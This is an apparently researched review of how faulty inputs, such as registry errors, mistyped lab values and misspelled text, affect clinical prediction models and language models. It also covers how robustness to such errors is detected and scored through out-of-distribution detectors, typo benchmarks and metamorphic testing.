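*Erroneous data* (Kristiansen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2022) focuses more on individual patients, since a model that performs well on average can still go wrong for any patient whose record is faulty. Danish health registries have a very good reputation, yet 12% of the people in the diabetes registry did not have diabetes, and 36% of the diagnoses in a registry of congenital heart disease were misclassified. Danish doctors correct a record by adding a later note, so the original error stays in the record and can affect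 every later prediction. Kristiansen and colleagues suggest letting patients see the data a model uses about them and request corrections.

### When the errors are in the training data

Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025), in *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, studied wrong diagnoses in the data used to fit a model. They used the records of 6,794 Americans aged 55 or over, half of whom had dementia or a related condition, to fit models that predict who had it. The inputs were yes-or-no entries for groups of other diagnoses, such as tuberculosis. The researchers changed 5% to 30% of these entries and refitted the models.

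They changed entries in three ways, based on the same theory of missing data that tab_err uses: flipping entries at random, flipping some entries for the people with the most diagnoses in other groups, and only changing "no" to "yes". With each method, accuracy and AUROC fell as errors increased for logistic regression, XGBoost and support vector machine models.

The weights of individual diagnoses changed much more. With 5% of entries flipped at random, the largest weight in the logistic model fell from 0.98 to 0.37, and the weight for tuberculosis fell from 0.83 to 0.05. The diagnosis group that had ranked fifth now ranked first. The average weight over all diagnoses did not change significantly, so reporting only the average would have hidden these changes.

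Such a small error rate probably had such a large effect because many diagnoses are rare. If 2% of people have had tuberculosis, flipping 5% of all entries leaves 1.9% of people with a correct "yes" and gives another 4.9% a false one. This makes 72% of the positive entries wrong, compared with 12% in the Danish diabetes registry. The results are therefore a reason for caution when using a model's weights to identify causes of disease, but they are little evidence of how a finished model would respond to one mistyped number.

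### True values that models ignore

A model can also respond too little to its inputs. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models raise their estimate of a patient's risk of dying when vital signs become dangerous.

The main models learned from 21,139 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. The researchers made test cases from the data of five real patients who had survived and had healthy readings. They moved one or more vital signs into a dangerous range and kept them there for 48 hours. A case counted as recognised if the model's predicted risk exceeded the alert threshold, which was 22% for one of the networks.

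Two of the three main models were LSTMs, neural networks that process readings in time order. The "channel-wise" version first processes each vital sign separately. The models recognised these shares of the dangerous cases:

| Model | One abnormal vital sign | Several abnormal vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

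The channel-wise network predicted a risk of death of no more than about 8% when body temperature fell below 34 °C. Its predictions were also inconsistent for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from a patient's eye, speech and movement responses. It predicted a 1% risk for one patient with a total score of 10, but a 58% risk for another who differed only in having a better movement score.

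Logistic regression fails because it gives each input a weight with one sign, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the input increases. But both very slow and very fast breathing are dangerous. In every case where six vital signs were all dangerously high, the logistic model predicted a lower risk than for the healthy starting patient.

Of the tree-based models, XGBoost and AdaBoost hardly reacted to the changes, while a random forest responded well to most of them. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, did better than the LSTM but still missed very slow breathing and very high temperatures. Neither giving extra weight to the patients who died nor creating artificial records of similar patients solved the problem.

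Pias and colleagues attribute the failures to training data in which most values are near normal and dangerous extremes are rare. Their test may also be somewhat too strict. It counts every dangerous case as a death, based mostly on ranges from the medical literature, and doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases. A patient with one alarming vital sign and otherwise healthy readings may well survive with treatment. Even so, it is hard to justify a model that predicts a lower risk when six vital signs become dangerous.

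Pias and colleagues distinguish responsiveness from robustness, which means that small disturbances do not change a prediction. The two can conflict, because one extreme value among normal ones may be either an emergency or a typing error. Duration helps to tell them apart, since a mistyped temperature usually affects a single reading, while real hypothermia lasts for several. A good test should therefore apply both brief errors, as in the study by Sung and colleagues, and lasting changes, as in the study by Pias and colleagues, to the same model.

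### Detecting unusual inputs

Developers can add a separate detector that compares each new patient's data with the training data, a method called out-of-distribution detection. The simplest version measures how far a value is from the average. Suppose creatinine in the training data averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The mistyped 10 is then 11 standard deviations above the average, and the 88 is more than 100 above it. The 2.0 is only one standard deviation above the average, so it looks normal.

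Better detectors consider all the inputs together, so they can flag a weight of 27 kg in someone 175 cm tall even if both values are common separately. They do this in several ways:

- The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient is from the average, taking into account which inputs usually rise and fall together.
- The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data is around a patient with how crowded it is around that patient's nearest neighbours.
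- An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress a record and then rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar records well and strange ones badly, so a large difference is a warning.

A simpler method is to use the prediction model's own uncertainty, which should be higher for an unusual patient. The creatinine example shows why this can fail. With the correct value of 1.0, the model gives a 90% probability that the event will not happen. With the mistyped 10, it gives a 99% probability that the event will happen, and with 88 that probability is almost 100%. A detector that looked for low confidence would be less likely to flag the two errors than the correct value. It would be most likely to flag a creatinine of 3.75, where the predicted risk is exactly 50%, although that value is plausible for someone with kidney disease.

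In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used two large databases of American intensive-care patients to test whether models are less certain about a patient's record after one value has been altered. They trained several kinds of model to predict death, then multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set. They repeated this 100 times for each factor.

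Most models became more certain as the errors grew, and using their uncertainty to find the altered records was much worse than guessing. Combining several networks did not generally help. Far from the training data, the networks can all be confident of the same answer, rather than disagreeing about a strange input as is usually hoped. Ulmer and Cinà later proved that such combinations can fail for the same reason as single networks.

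Two uncertainty methods were exceptions. Bayes-by-Backprop predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.6 compared with about 0.85 for the best models. The other, a group of networks trained to stay different from one another, did well on these errors but not consistently in other tests. An autoencoder and a simpler statistical model of the data also detected the altered records well.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the test with newer detectors. On one of the databases, they obtained these AUROC values, where 0.5 again means guessing:

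| Detector | Input × 10 | Input × 100 | Input × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a standard neural network | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| Confidence of a transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Mahalanobis distance, calculated inside a network | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| Autoencoder | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |

The transformer avoided the worst overconfidence, but its confidence was still no better than guessing at detecting a tenfold error. Measuring how far a patient is from the training data made the biggest difference. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore qualify the earlier pessimism, concluding that a detector built on top of a prediction model can work well if it uses this distance.

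These tests differ from real typing errors because the researchers changed only one input at a time. Many of the inputs were summaries, such as the highest or average heart rate over a period. A mistyped heart rate would change the highest value, the average and the spread together, which might make the error easier or harder to detect.

Smaller errors remain difficult to detect. When the researchers trained detectors on patients over 70 and tested whether they could recognise younger patients as different, every method performed close to random guessing. A detector that cannot tell that a whole group of patients is different has little chance of finding a single plausible wrong value.

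False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose three records in a thousand contain an error, and a detector finds all three but also flags 5% of the correct records. Staff would receive about 50 false alarms for every three errors found. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing a detector by running a series of tests on the particular medical dataset, because results from other datasets may not apply.

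Newer types of prediction model still have these problems. TabPFN and similar models make predictions for a table from example rows, without further training. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied whether detectors for these models can recognise a category that is absent from the examples without rejecting new people or businesses in familiar categories. On one table about gestures, TabPFN's typical confidence was 0.98 for familiar sources of data, 0.51 for new sources, and 0.76 for a gesture category it had never seen. A detector that flagged low confidence would therefore have flagged legitimate newcomers before the unknown category. A distance-based detector was better at finding the unknown category but also flagged newcomers.

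Wu and colleagues leave out some of the known people or businesses, measure how unusual these then appear, and use the result as the standard for newcomers. Their method, which combines distance and confidence, beat 16 other detectors on 14 tables. They did not test typing errors, but a hospital could use the same idea to avoid flagging every patient from a new ward.

### What intensive-care staff said

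Staff often recognise bad data from things the model has no information about. Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026), in *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, interviewed 14 nurses, doctors and other clinicians in an American heart and chest surgery unit in November 2023. One nurse explained that a patient brushing their teeth can make the heart monitor signal a dangerous rhythm, but someone at the bedside can see the toothbrush. A nursing coordinator wondered how to tell the machine that its data "may not be valid" and how its predictions would then change.

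The staff also worried about old data. Nurses fall behind with their records when the unit is busy, and one surgeon noted that they may record vital signs only every few hours. Sung and colleagues found that such delays barely affected average accuracy, but average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model predicts for a patient whose condition has changed since the last entry. Barry and colleagues suggest warning users when a prediction relies on missing or outdated values.

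Nurses in the unit often check a reading before telling a doctor about it, and another surgeon wanted AI alerts to be checked too. Checking delays an alert, though, and staff rarely used the unit's existing sepsis prediction tool, partly because they found its alerts late or inaccurate.

A high alert threshold would not remove the problem. Staff who gave a figure wanted the system to be at least 75% confident before it alerted them, mainly to avoid false alarms. The mistyped creatinine of 10 gives a risk of 99%, so it would pass nearly any threshold they proposed. Barry and colleagues also recommend letting staff see the main inputs behind a prediction. Here, staff would see the creatinine of 10 and could compare it with the laboratory report.

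## How language models handle misspelled text

The words around a misspelling usually show what the user meant, but how well a language model can use them depends partly on how it processes text.

### From letters to tokens

A language model usually processes text as tokens rather than letter by letter. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, and a program called a tokenizer splits the text into them. The model replaces each token with a long row of numbers that it learned in training. The tokenizer usually keeps a common word as one token and splits a rare or misspelled word into several.

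Each family of models has its own list of tokens. As an illustration, a tokenizer might split "diabetes" and two misspellings like this:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| diabetes | diabetes |
| diabetis | di + abet + is |
| diabtes | di + ab + tes |

In the second row, one wrong letter has replaced a single token with three, none of which relates to diabetes on its own. The two spellings look alike to a human reader, but the model receives entirely different numbers. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brittlebench* that two versions of a whole question can likewise mean the same thing to a person but reach the model as completely different tokens.

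Models often still recover the meaning of a misspelled word. In each of a model's many layers, the numbers for one token take in information from earlier tokens. After a few layers, the numbers for "is", the last token of "diabetis", can represent the whole word. Text from the internet also contains many misspellings, in the same kinds of sentence as the correct words, so a model can learn in training that "diabetis" tends to appear near "insulin" and "blood sugar". Often the model can answer from the rest of the question. Someone who asks which foods raise blood sugar in type 2 diabetis would get the same answer if the last word were missing.

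Unfamiliar spelling still affects a model's internal processing. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model on simple stories without typing errors and counted the features, or recurring patterns, active inside it. Nearly 30% more features were active when every word contained an error than when the text was clean. Splitting words into different tokens cannot explain the increase, because each character was always a separate token. Ordinary models should be less affected, because their training text includes misspellings.

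### Realistic errors in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tests 18 open models with MulTypo, a program that imitates errors on a physical keyboard. The tester sets the error rate as a share of words, so a rate of 10% puts five errors into a 50-word question. For each error, MulTypo makes four choices:

1. **The word.** Longer words attract more errors. The probability is proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as a four-letter one. After an error, the word's weight is halved.
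2. **The position.** The first letter never changes. The last letter is twice as likely to change as the second, and the probability rises evenly in between.
3. **The kind of error.** Insertions make up 15.25% of errors. Replacements, omissions and transpositions make up 28.25% each.
4. **The key.** Replacements and insertions use the key immediately to the left or right. Transpositions only swap letters that a ten-finger typist types with different hands.

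"Diabetes" can therefore become "diabwtes" or "daibetes", but not "diabtees", because the left hand types both the "t" and the "e".

MulTypo never alters numbers, whether written as digits or as words such as "three" and "hundred", because changing a number in a mathematics problem usually changes the right answer. The test would then penalise a model for correctly solving the problem it received. The researchers accept that leaving numbers unchanged makes the errors slightly less realistic. The results therefore apply only to errors that preserve the right answer, and don't show how models handle a mistyped dose or payment.

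To check whether the errors looked human, the researchers showed at least 15 people per language 30 sentences. Half had errors from MulTypo, and half had random errors of the same four kinds, made without regard to keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the 15 random ones. MulTypo did significantly better in all of the 12 languages except Arabic. The evidence is weaker for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian, because more than half of the judges had only a basic knowledge of the language. Sentences with more errors seemed less natural.

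The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families and had 1 to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. With 10% of words misspelled, the Qwen models' average score for reading comprehension fell from just over 50 to about 45. Their score hardly changed for inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. OLMo's inference score fell by less than 10 points even with 70% of words misspelled. Mathematics scores fell more, from about 48 to 33 for Gemma with 40% of words misspelled and from about 40 to 27 for Qwen with 70% misspelled.

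The researchers also compared three sources of errors using one model, Gemma 3 4B, in English, German, French and Hindi. Each cell gives its scores with 10%, 40% and 70% of words misspelled:

| Source of errors | Inference | Reading comprehension | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | 55.8 / 49.3 / 43.2 | 76.6 / 64.9 / 61.9 | 53.8 / 42.7 / 38.8 |
| Random errors | 56.3 / 48.8 / 40.7 | 74.8 / 63.2 / 56.2 | 46.9 / 26.0 / 12.0 |
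| Wikipedia corrections | 57.7 / 50.2 / 38.8 | 73.1 / 63.6 / 52.7 | 53.3 / 36.2 / 16.4 |

Raw scores understate how much typos hurt inference, because guessing among the three possible answers scores about 33. As the level of MulTypo errors rose from 10% to 70%, this model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. In mathematics, where guessing scores close to zero, it lost 28% of its score.

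The model mostly performed better with MulTypo's errors than with random ones, especially in mathematics. The researchers suggest that its training text contained similar errors. This is plausible, but the last row counts against it. The Wikipedia errors came from real editors' corrections, yet in large numbers they harmed performance in mathematics far more than MulTypo's did. This may be partly because some of them replaced a word with one of different meaning. MulTypo also protects numbers from errors, which could explain some of the difference if the other two methods did not.

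The effect of misspellings varied widely by language. With 10% of words misspelled, Gemma's average score rose by 2% in English but fell by 1.5% in German, about 10% in Arabic and Bengali, and about 12% in Russian. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised most scores but did not reduce the loss from misspellings. Training the models to follow instructions had a similar effect.

### Misspelled words and missing words

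In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion. Joshi tested versions of GPT and Llama on three tasks: recognising the sentiment of a tweet, assigning a medical abstract to a disease category and answering a question about a medical note. BlueBERT, a medical text classifier, did only the first two.

The researchers misspelled words, removed them or replaced them with similar-sounding ones ("decease" for "disease"). They called a result stable if the score fell by less than 5% of its original value. Of 270 cases, 151 (56%) were either stable (113) or improved (38). In 15 cases, the score fell by more than half.

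The 270 cases are not 270 separate experiments. For the two classification tasks, the study counted accuracy and three related measures as four cases, although all four came from the same answers. Using one measure for each combination of model, task and alteration leaves 72 cases:

| Alteration | Improved | Stable | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
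| Similar-sounding words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The overall share that improved or stayed stable was still 56%, but it was 63% for misspellings and only 33% for removed words. This makes sense because a misspelled word keeps most of its letters, while the model has to guess a missing word from context. Sometimes it can't, such as when a patient leaves out the name of a drug. The model should then ask for the name, and a lower score does not show that it responded badly.

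Some of the improvements are also misleading. One abstract described gallbladder cancer, and its only correct label in the dataset was "digestive system disease". The model classified the clean text as a tumour, which was reasonable but scored as wrong. When the researchers misspelled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model gave the expected answer. Its score rose because the error had hidden the most important word in the text.

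The study's error rates are hard to judge because the article defines them in two ways. Under one definition, misspellings affect 10%, 30% or 50% of all characters. The highest rate would be about 21 times the 2.34% that Palin and colleagues measured on phones. Hardly anyone would send a doctor text with that many errors. For example, with nearly half its letters wrong, "discharge" might become "dixcjaegr".

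Elsewhere in the article, the percentages refer to words, and the program altered 20% to 50% of the letters in each chosen word. The lowest level would then affect roughly 2% to 5% of characters, which is close to the error rate of phone typing. The article's example fits this reading better, since it changes two of 18 words, turning "affect" into "affec" and "discharge" into "dicsharge". Even on this reading, the highest level misspells half the words, which may be useful as a stress test but does not represent how ordinary patients write.

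### One wrong key in Japanese

A single typing mistake can garble text more in Japanese than in English. People usually type the sound of a word in Roman letters, and software called an input method editor converts it into Japanese characters. Typing "sanka" produces the word for participation, but typing "sanak" produces two unrelated characters followed by a stray "k".

Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. They altered 10% of the suitable characters or words in each question, with at least one error, and left the answer choices intact. These were the average results:

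| Error in the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two Roman letters swapped before conversion | 56.2% |
| One Roman letter replaced before conversion | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide versions of Latin letters and digits | 61.0% |

The last three errors made almost no difference. In one question, the Japanese word for "currently" became the word for "original sin", which is pronounced the same, and the model still identified the right games console from the rest of the question. The last two errors affect only Latin letters and digits, so they leave most of a Japanese sentence unchanged.

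The most harmful errors may be less common in practice than in the test. Users see the converted text before they send it, and a string of nonsense is easier to notice than a real word with the wrong meaning. The program also swapped letters from random positions and replaced letters without regard to keyboard layout, so its errors were less realistic than MulTypo's. A test that reflects how Japanese users type would probably need fewer garbled words and more real words with the wrong meaning.

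### Typing errors and tone in medical advice

A misspelling can also change the advice a patient receives. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model, Palmyra-Med. They used invented messages from cancer patients and real health questions from Reddit. For each message, they recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

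The researchers then altered the messages in nine ways, including typing errors, extra spaces, uncertain wording and dramatic wording. After these alterations, the models' advice about self-care changed, in either direction, about 7% to 9% more often. HealthDay (2025) incorrectly reported that the models became 7% to 9% more likely to recommend self-care. The paper reports changes towards self-care separately.

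The following figures are percentage points above the variation that the researchers found when they put the same unaltered message to a model again:

| Alteration | Self-care advice changed | Changed towards self-care | Wrongly changed towards self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
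| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

For typing errors, the 1.0-point increase towards self-care had a margin of error of 2.6 points, so it could easily be chance. If both rates are shares of all cases, as the definitions suggest, most of the extra changes were towards more care. Dramatic wording had a much clearer effect, but it combined exclamations such as "good heavens" and "wow" with words such as "really" and "very", so the study cannot separate the effects of slang and drama.

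Typing errors increased wrong changes towards self-care, judged against clinicians' answers, by 1.8 points, with a margin of 1.6. They also slightly increased advice against seeing a clinician.

The typing errors were only partly realistic. A program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, close to the error rate for phone typing. But it chose the letters without regard to keyboard layout and sometimes added capitals, turning "past few days" into "pastV feWw days". Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages to change their tone. The researchers checked the rewrites by hand, but a rewritten message can differ in more than tone.

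Two further results make it harder to single out misspellings as the cause. In a separate test on 1,333 medical cases, typing errors and all-lowercase text each reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 7%. The researchers also repeated the advice test with the models' random variation turned off. Their table shows that self-care advice changed in 24.8% of cases with typing errors and 24.0% of unaltered cases, although they assume in the paper's text that the second figure is zero.

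### Why the results differ

The studies used very different amounts of error. Converting their rates to shares of misspelled words makes them easier to compare. The conversions from characters assume five-letter words and errors that fall independently:

| Test | Stated rate | Words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Phone typing, measured by Palin and colleagues | 2.34% of characters | About 11% |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | 3% of characters | About 14% |
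| MulTypo | 10%, 40% and 70% of words | 10% to 70% |
| Joshi, if the rates refer to words | 10%, 30% and 50% of words | 10% to 50% |
| Joshi, if the rates refer to characters | 10%, 30% and 50% of characters | About 41% to 97% |

MulTypo's lowest level, 10%, is a reasonable imitation of careless phone typing, so the losses at that level are the most relevant to most users. The higher levels are stress tests.

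Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Joshi calls a loss of 4% stable, while the MulTypo paper counts it as a decline. Under Joshi's rule, the MulTypo results for English at the 10% level would count as an improvement for Gemma, stable for OLMo (down 3.0%) and a small decline for Qwen (down 5.6%). Two of the three model families would therefore be stable or better, which is close to the 63% that Joshi found for misspellings. But across all eight languages with enough data, only 8 of the 24 combinations of language and model family would be stable or better, so the choice of language matters as much as how losses are labeled.

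Gourabathina and colleagues used a stricter measure, which counts any change in the advice. A model can change its advice for many patients without becoming less accurate on average if about as many changes improve the advice as worsen it.

The effect of a misspelling depends on the task, because some texts repeat their key information. A medical abstract may mention the heart ten times, so a misspelling in one sentence rarely affects its category. A mathematics problem may state only once that one person has twice as many apples as another, and if the model misreads "twice", every later step is wrong. The MulTypo researchers also limited mathematics answers to 200 tokens, which left the models little room to work out what a garbled question meant.

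Larger models tend to lose less of their score when text is misspelled, but not always. At MulTypo's 10% level, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest 3.7%. For Qwen, the smallest and largest both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. A model that scores well on clean text can still lose a lot when the text contains errors. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models recognise what a user is asking for. Qwen2 7B was the most accurate on clean requests, but with typing errors it lost nearly nine times as many percentage points as the newer Qwen2.5 7B, which lost 1.3. The test used one random set of errors and 500 requests, so the exact ratio may not hold in another run.

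### Newer models

In tests, misspellings still lower the accuracy of more recent models. Suresh and colleagues misspelled 5% of the words in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini. It fell from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that reasons before it answers. In most cases this model's written reasoning suggested that it had detected the error, so detecting a misspelling does not always lead to the right answer.

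These losses are surprisingly large for so few errors. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when 5% of words were misspelled, but only another 6 when the rate rose to 75%. If misspellings were the only cause, fifteen times as many would probably have lowered the score much further, so something else in the altered questions may have contributed.

Romanou and colleagues found a much smaller effect in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, also from 2025. Typing errors lowered its MMLU score by only about 2%, although the default settings gave each word a 50% chance of an error. In the same study, the most harmful change to the words lowered GPT-5's score by 9.3 points and Claude's by 6.5, averaged over six sets of questions. That change was not always a typing error, because the test also deleted small words such as "of" and split or merged words. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may cope better in normal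 use.

More reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. When Claude worked through the questions step by step, its accuracy rose, but typing errors, deleted words and extra spaces still lowered it by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 also rated Claude's reasoning as worse on the altered questions.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) added typing errors to Korean exam questions and tested several models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a 2026 model. Written Korean groups its letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, so one wrong letter changes the whole block. Letter errors reduced the accuracy of both Flash-Lite and the much larger Qwen3 235B more than missing spaces did, and the researchers conclude that the weakness does not depend only on model size. But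 Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive model, and the standard prompt told models to output only the letter of the answer, so the test shows little about how the largest 2026 models handle misspellings when they have time to reason.

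## How a system's response is scored

To score a test, the tester has to know how the system should have responded. This is easy when someone enters a weight of 7.2.0 in a form, because the form should reject it. It is harder when a language model receives a misspelled medical question, because many answers can be right and somebody would have to read them all. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of telling a right output from a wrong one.

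A tester can score a system's response to an answer-preserving error without knowing the right answer. If a misspelling doesn't change what a patient is asking, for example, the system should give the same advice with and without it, so the tester can compare the two answers. For an error that changes the answer, the tester has to decide beforehand what the system should do.

### Comparing two outputs

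This comparison is a form of metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for programs whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily tell whether a route of length 34 is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The tester runs the program both ways, and if the distances differ, at least one is wrong.

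The rule that connects the two runs is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Here *f* is the system, *x*₁ the original input and *x*₂ the altered one. For a misspelling, *R*ᵢ means that *x*₂ is *x*₁ with a word misspelled, and *R*ₒ means that the two answers agree. Other relations require the answers to differ, as when the tester replaces a word with its opposite. The method also works for numbers. A risk calculator should give the same risk whether the user enters a given weight in kilograms or pounds, provided they select the matching unit.

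Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now several generations old. They used 36 relations and four tasks, including answering questions about a passage and judging the sentiment of a sentence. On average, 18% of the tests broke the relation, compared with 21% for keyboard slips and 20% for misspellings.

The original texts came with answers that people had marked as correct, so the researchers could also see what the method misses:

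| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

A model that gives the same wrong answer to both the original and the altered input passes the test. In about 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong and the altered input didn't reveal the error. Some of these answers may have been acceptable, because one task allowed several right answers and the researchers compared the model's answer with only one.

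A broken relation does not always indicate a fault either. Cho and colleagues read 967 of the failures and judged 62% of them genuine. The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little. In one case, a program changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", and many people could not answer the altered question. Others came from the software that compared the answers, which sometimes failed to recognise two ways of saying that the answer was unknown.

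*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a trade-off between missing faults when a relation is too loose and raising false alarms when it is too strict. For example, if a tester requires two pieces of medical advice to match word for word, nearly every pair will fail, but if the advice only has to be on the same subject, a changed dose will pass.

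Zheng and colleagues also warn that a language model can answer the same input differently each time, so one failure may be chance. Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 failed tests nine times. Counting the first run, 62% failed in most of the ten runs, but only 28% failed in all ten. But repetition didn't separate real faults from false alarms. Badly altered inputs were among the most persistent failures, with 46% failing every time, because garbled words such as "apitpul" were the same in every run.

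A better control is to repeat the unaltered input too. When Gourabathina and colleagues did this with their medical messages, much of the change in self-care advice happened without any typing error.

For agents, the tester can compare what they did instead of what they wrote. In a flight-booking test in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), the agent passes if the right passenger ends up with a confirmed booking, whatever steps it took. Alterations to the requests included different wording, irrelevant details and users correcting themselves midway. The success rate with Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1% at the highest level of alteration tested.

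Gupta also counts how often an agent succeeds in every repeated run of a task. On unaltered and altered travel tasks together, one type of agent succeeded in 87.5% of single runs but completed both runs of a task only 75% of the time. These figures are rough because there were only five travel tasks. The difference matters for anyone who uses an agent every day, because an agent with an independent 90% chance of success in each run has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

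### When the error changes the answer

MulTypo avoided this problem by not altering numbers. A tester who includes mistyped doses has to specify the right response to each one.

Xian, Baker and colleagues, in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, suggest listing the situations that matter most for a particular use. Their example is a chatbot that sells over-the-counter medicines. It may refuse a request if the patient won't give enough information, and it must refuse to supply prescription drugs. The list also includes typing errors and drugs that do not exist, but a tester would have to add how the chatbot should respond to them. For example, the chatbot could answer if a misspelled name is still recognisable, ask which drug the patient means if the name could refer to two, and otherwise tell the patient that it knows of no such drug.

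The specification should also cover lucky guesses. Suppose a patient's weight of 72 kg is entered as 720, and a model calculates the dose for 72 kg without mentioning the change. The model would get full marks if only the dose were scored. A stricter scoring rule would also require the model to state the weight it used, because its next guess may be wrong.

Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, score noticing a problem separately from dealing with it. They gave 11 language models 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, books, news, sports goods and local businesses. In one, the user wants a book with print larger than 12 point, but the available information doesn't include print size. The score has three parts: *D*, the share of flawed requests that the model notices; *L*, how well it identifies the problem in those cases; and *S*, how well it then responds, for example by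 asking or refusing. The overall score is

*D* × 2*LS* / (*L* + *S*)

GPT-5.5 noticed 59.6% of the flaws and scored 0.917 for *L* and 0.826 for *S*, which gives 0.52 overall. It lost most of its marks by not noticing flaws. The highest noticing rate was 60.0%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three language models marked the responses. Two graduate students checked 500 responses and agreed with 82.6% of the marks, so gaps of a point or less between the leading models mean little.

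A model that objected to every request would score 100% on *D*, because none of the benchmark's main measures counts objections to sound requests. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data, avoids this by plotting how often an agent asks for clarification when the task is ambiguous against how often it asks when the task is clear.

### What each measure leaves out

Six measures are common, and each can make a system look better or worse than it is:

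| Measure | Calculation | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | Accuracy on clean inputs minus accuracy on altered ones | New wrong answers offset by new right ones |
| Flips | Share of answers that change when the input is altered | Whether the changes were for the better |
| Errors caught | Share of errors that the system refuses, questions or corrects | False alarms, and which kinds of error it misses |
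| Silent failures | Share of errors that produce a wrong result without any warning | How serious the results are |
| False alarms | Share of correct entries that the system flags | How few of the warnings are real |
| Size of the resulting error | Difference or ratio between the actual and the right output | How much harm an error of that size does |

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 78 after the tester adds misspellings. Accuracy has fallen by only 2 points, but the model may have got 12 questions newly wrong and 10 newly right. In that case, at least 22 answers have changed, and the 10 new correct answers don't help the people who receive the 12 new wrong ones.

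*Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fall in accuracy on faulty inputs as a proportion of accuracy on clean ones. A fall from 80% to 60% is then a loss of 25%, while a fall from 40% to 20% is a loss of 50%, although both are 20 percentage points. By this measure, agents' scores fell by about 40% when users' requests had missing details, false assumptions or unclear wording.

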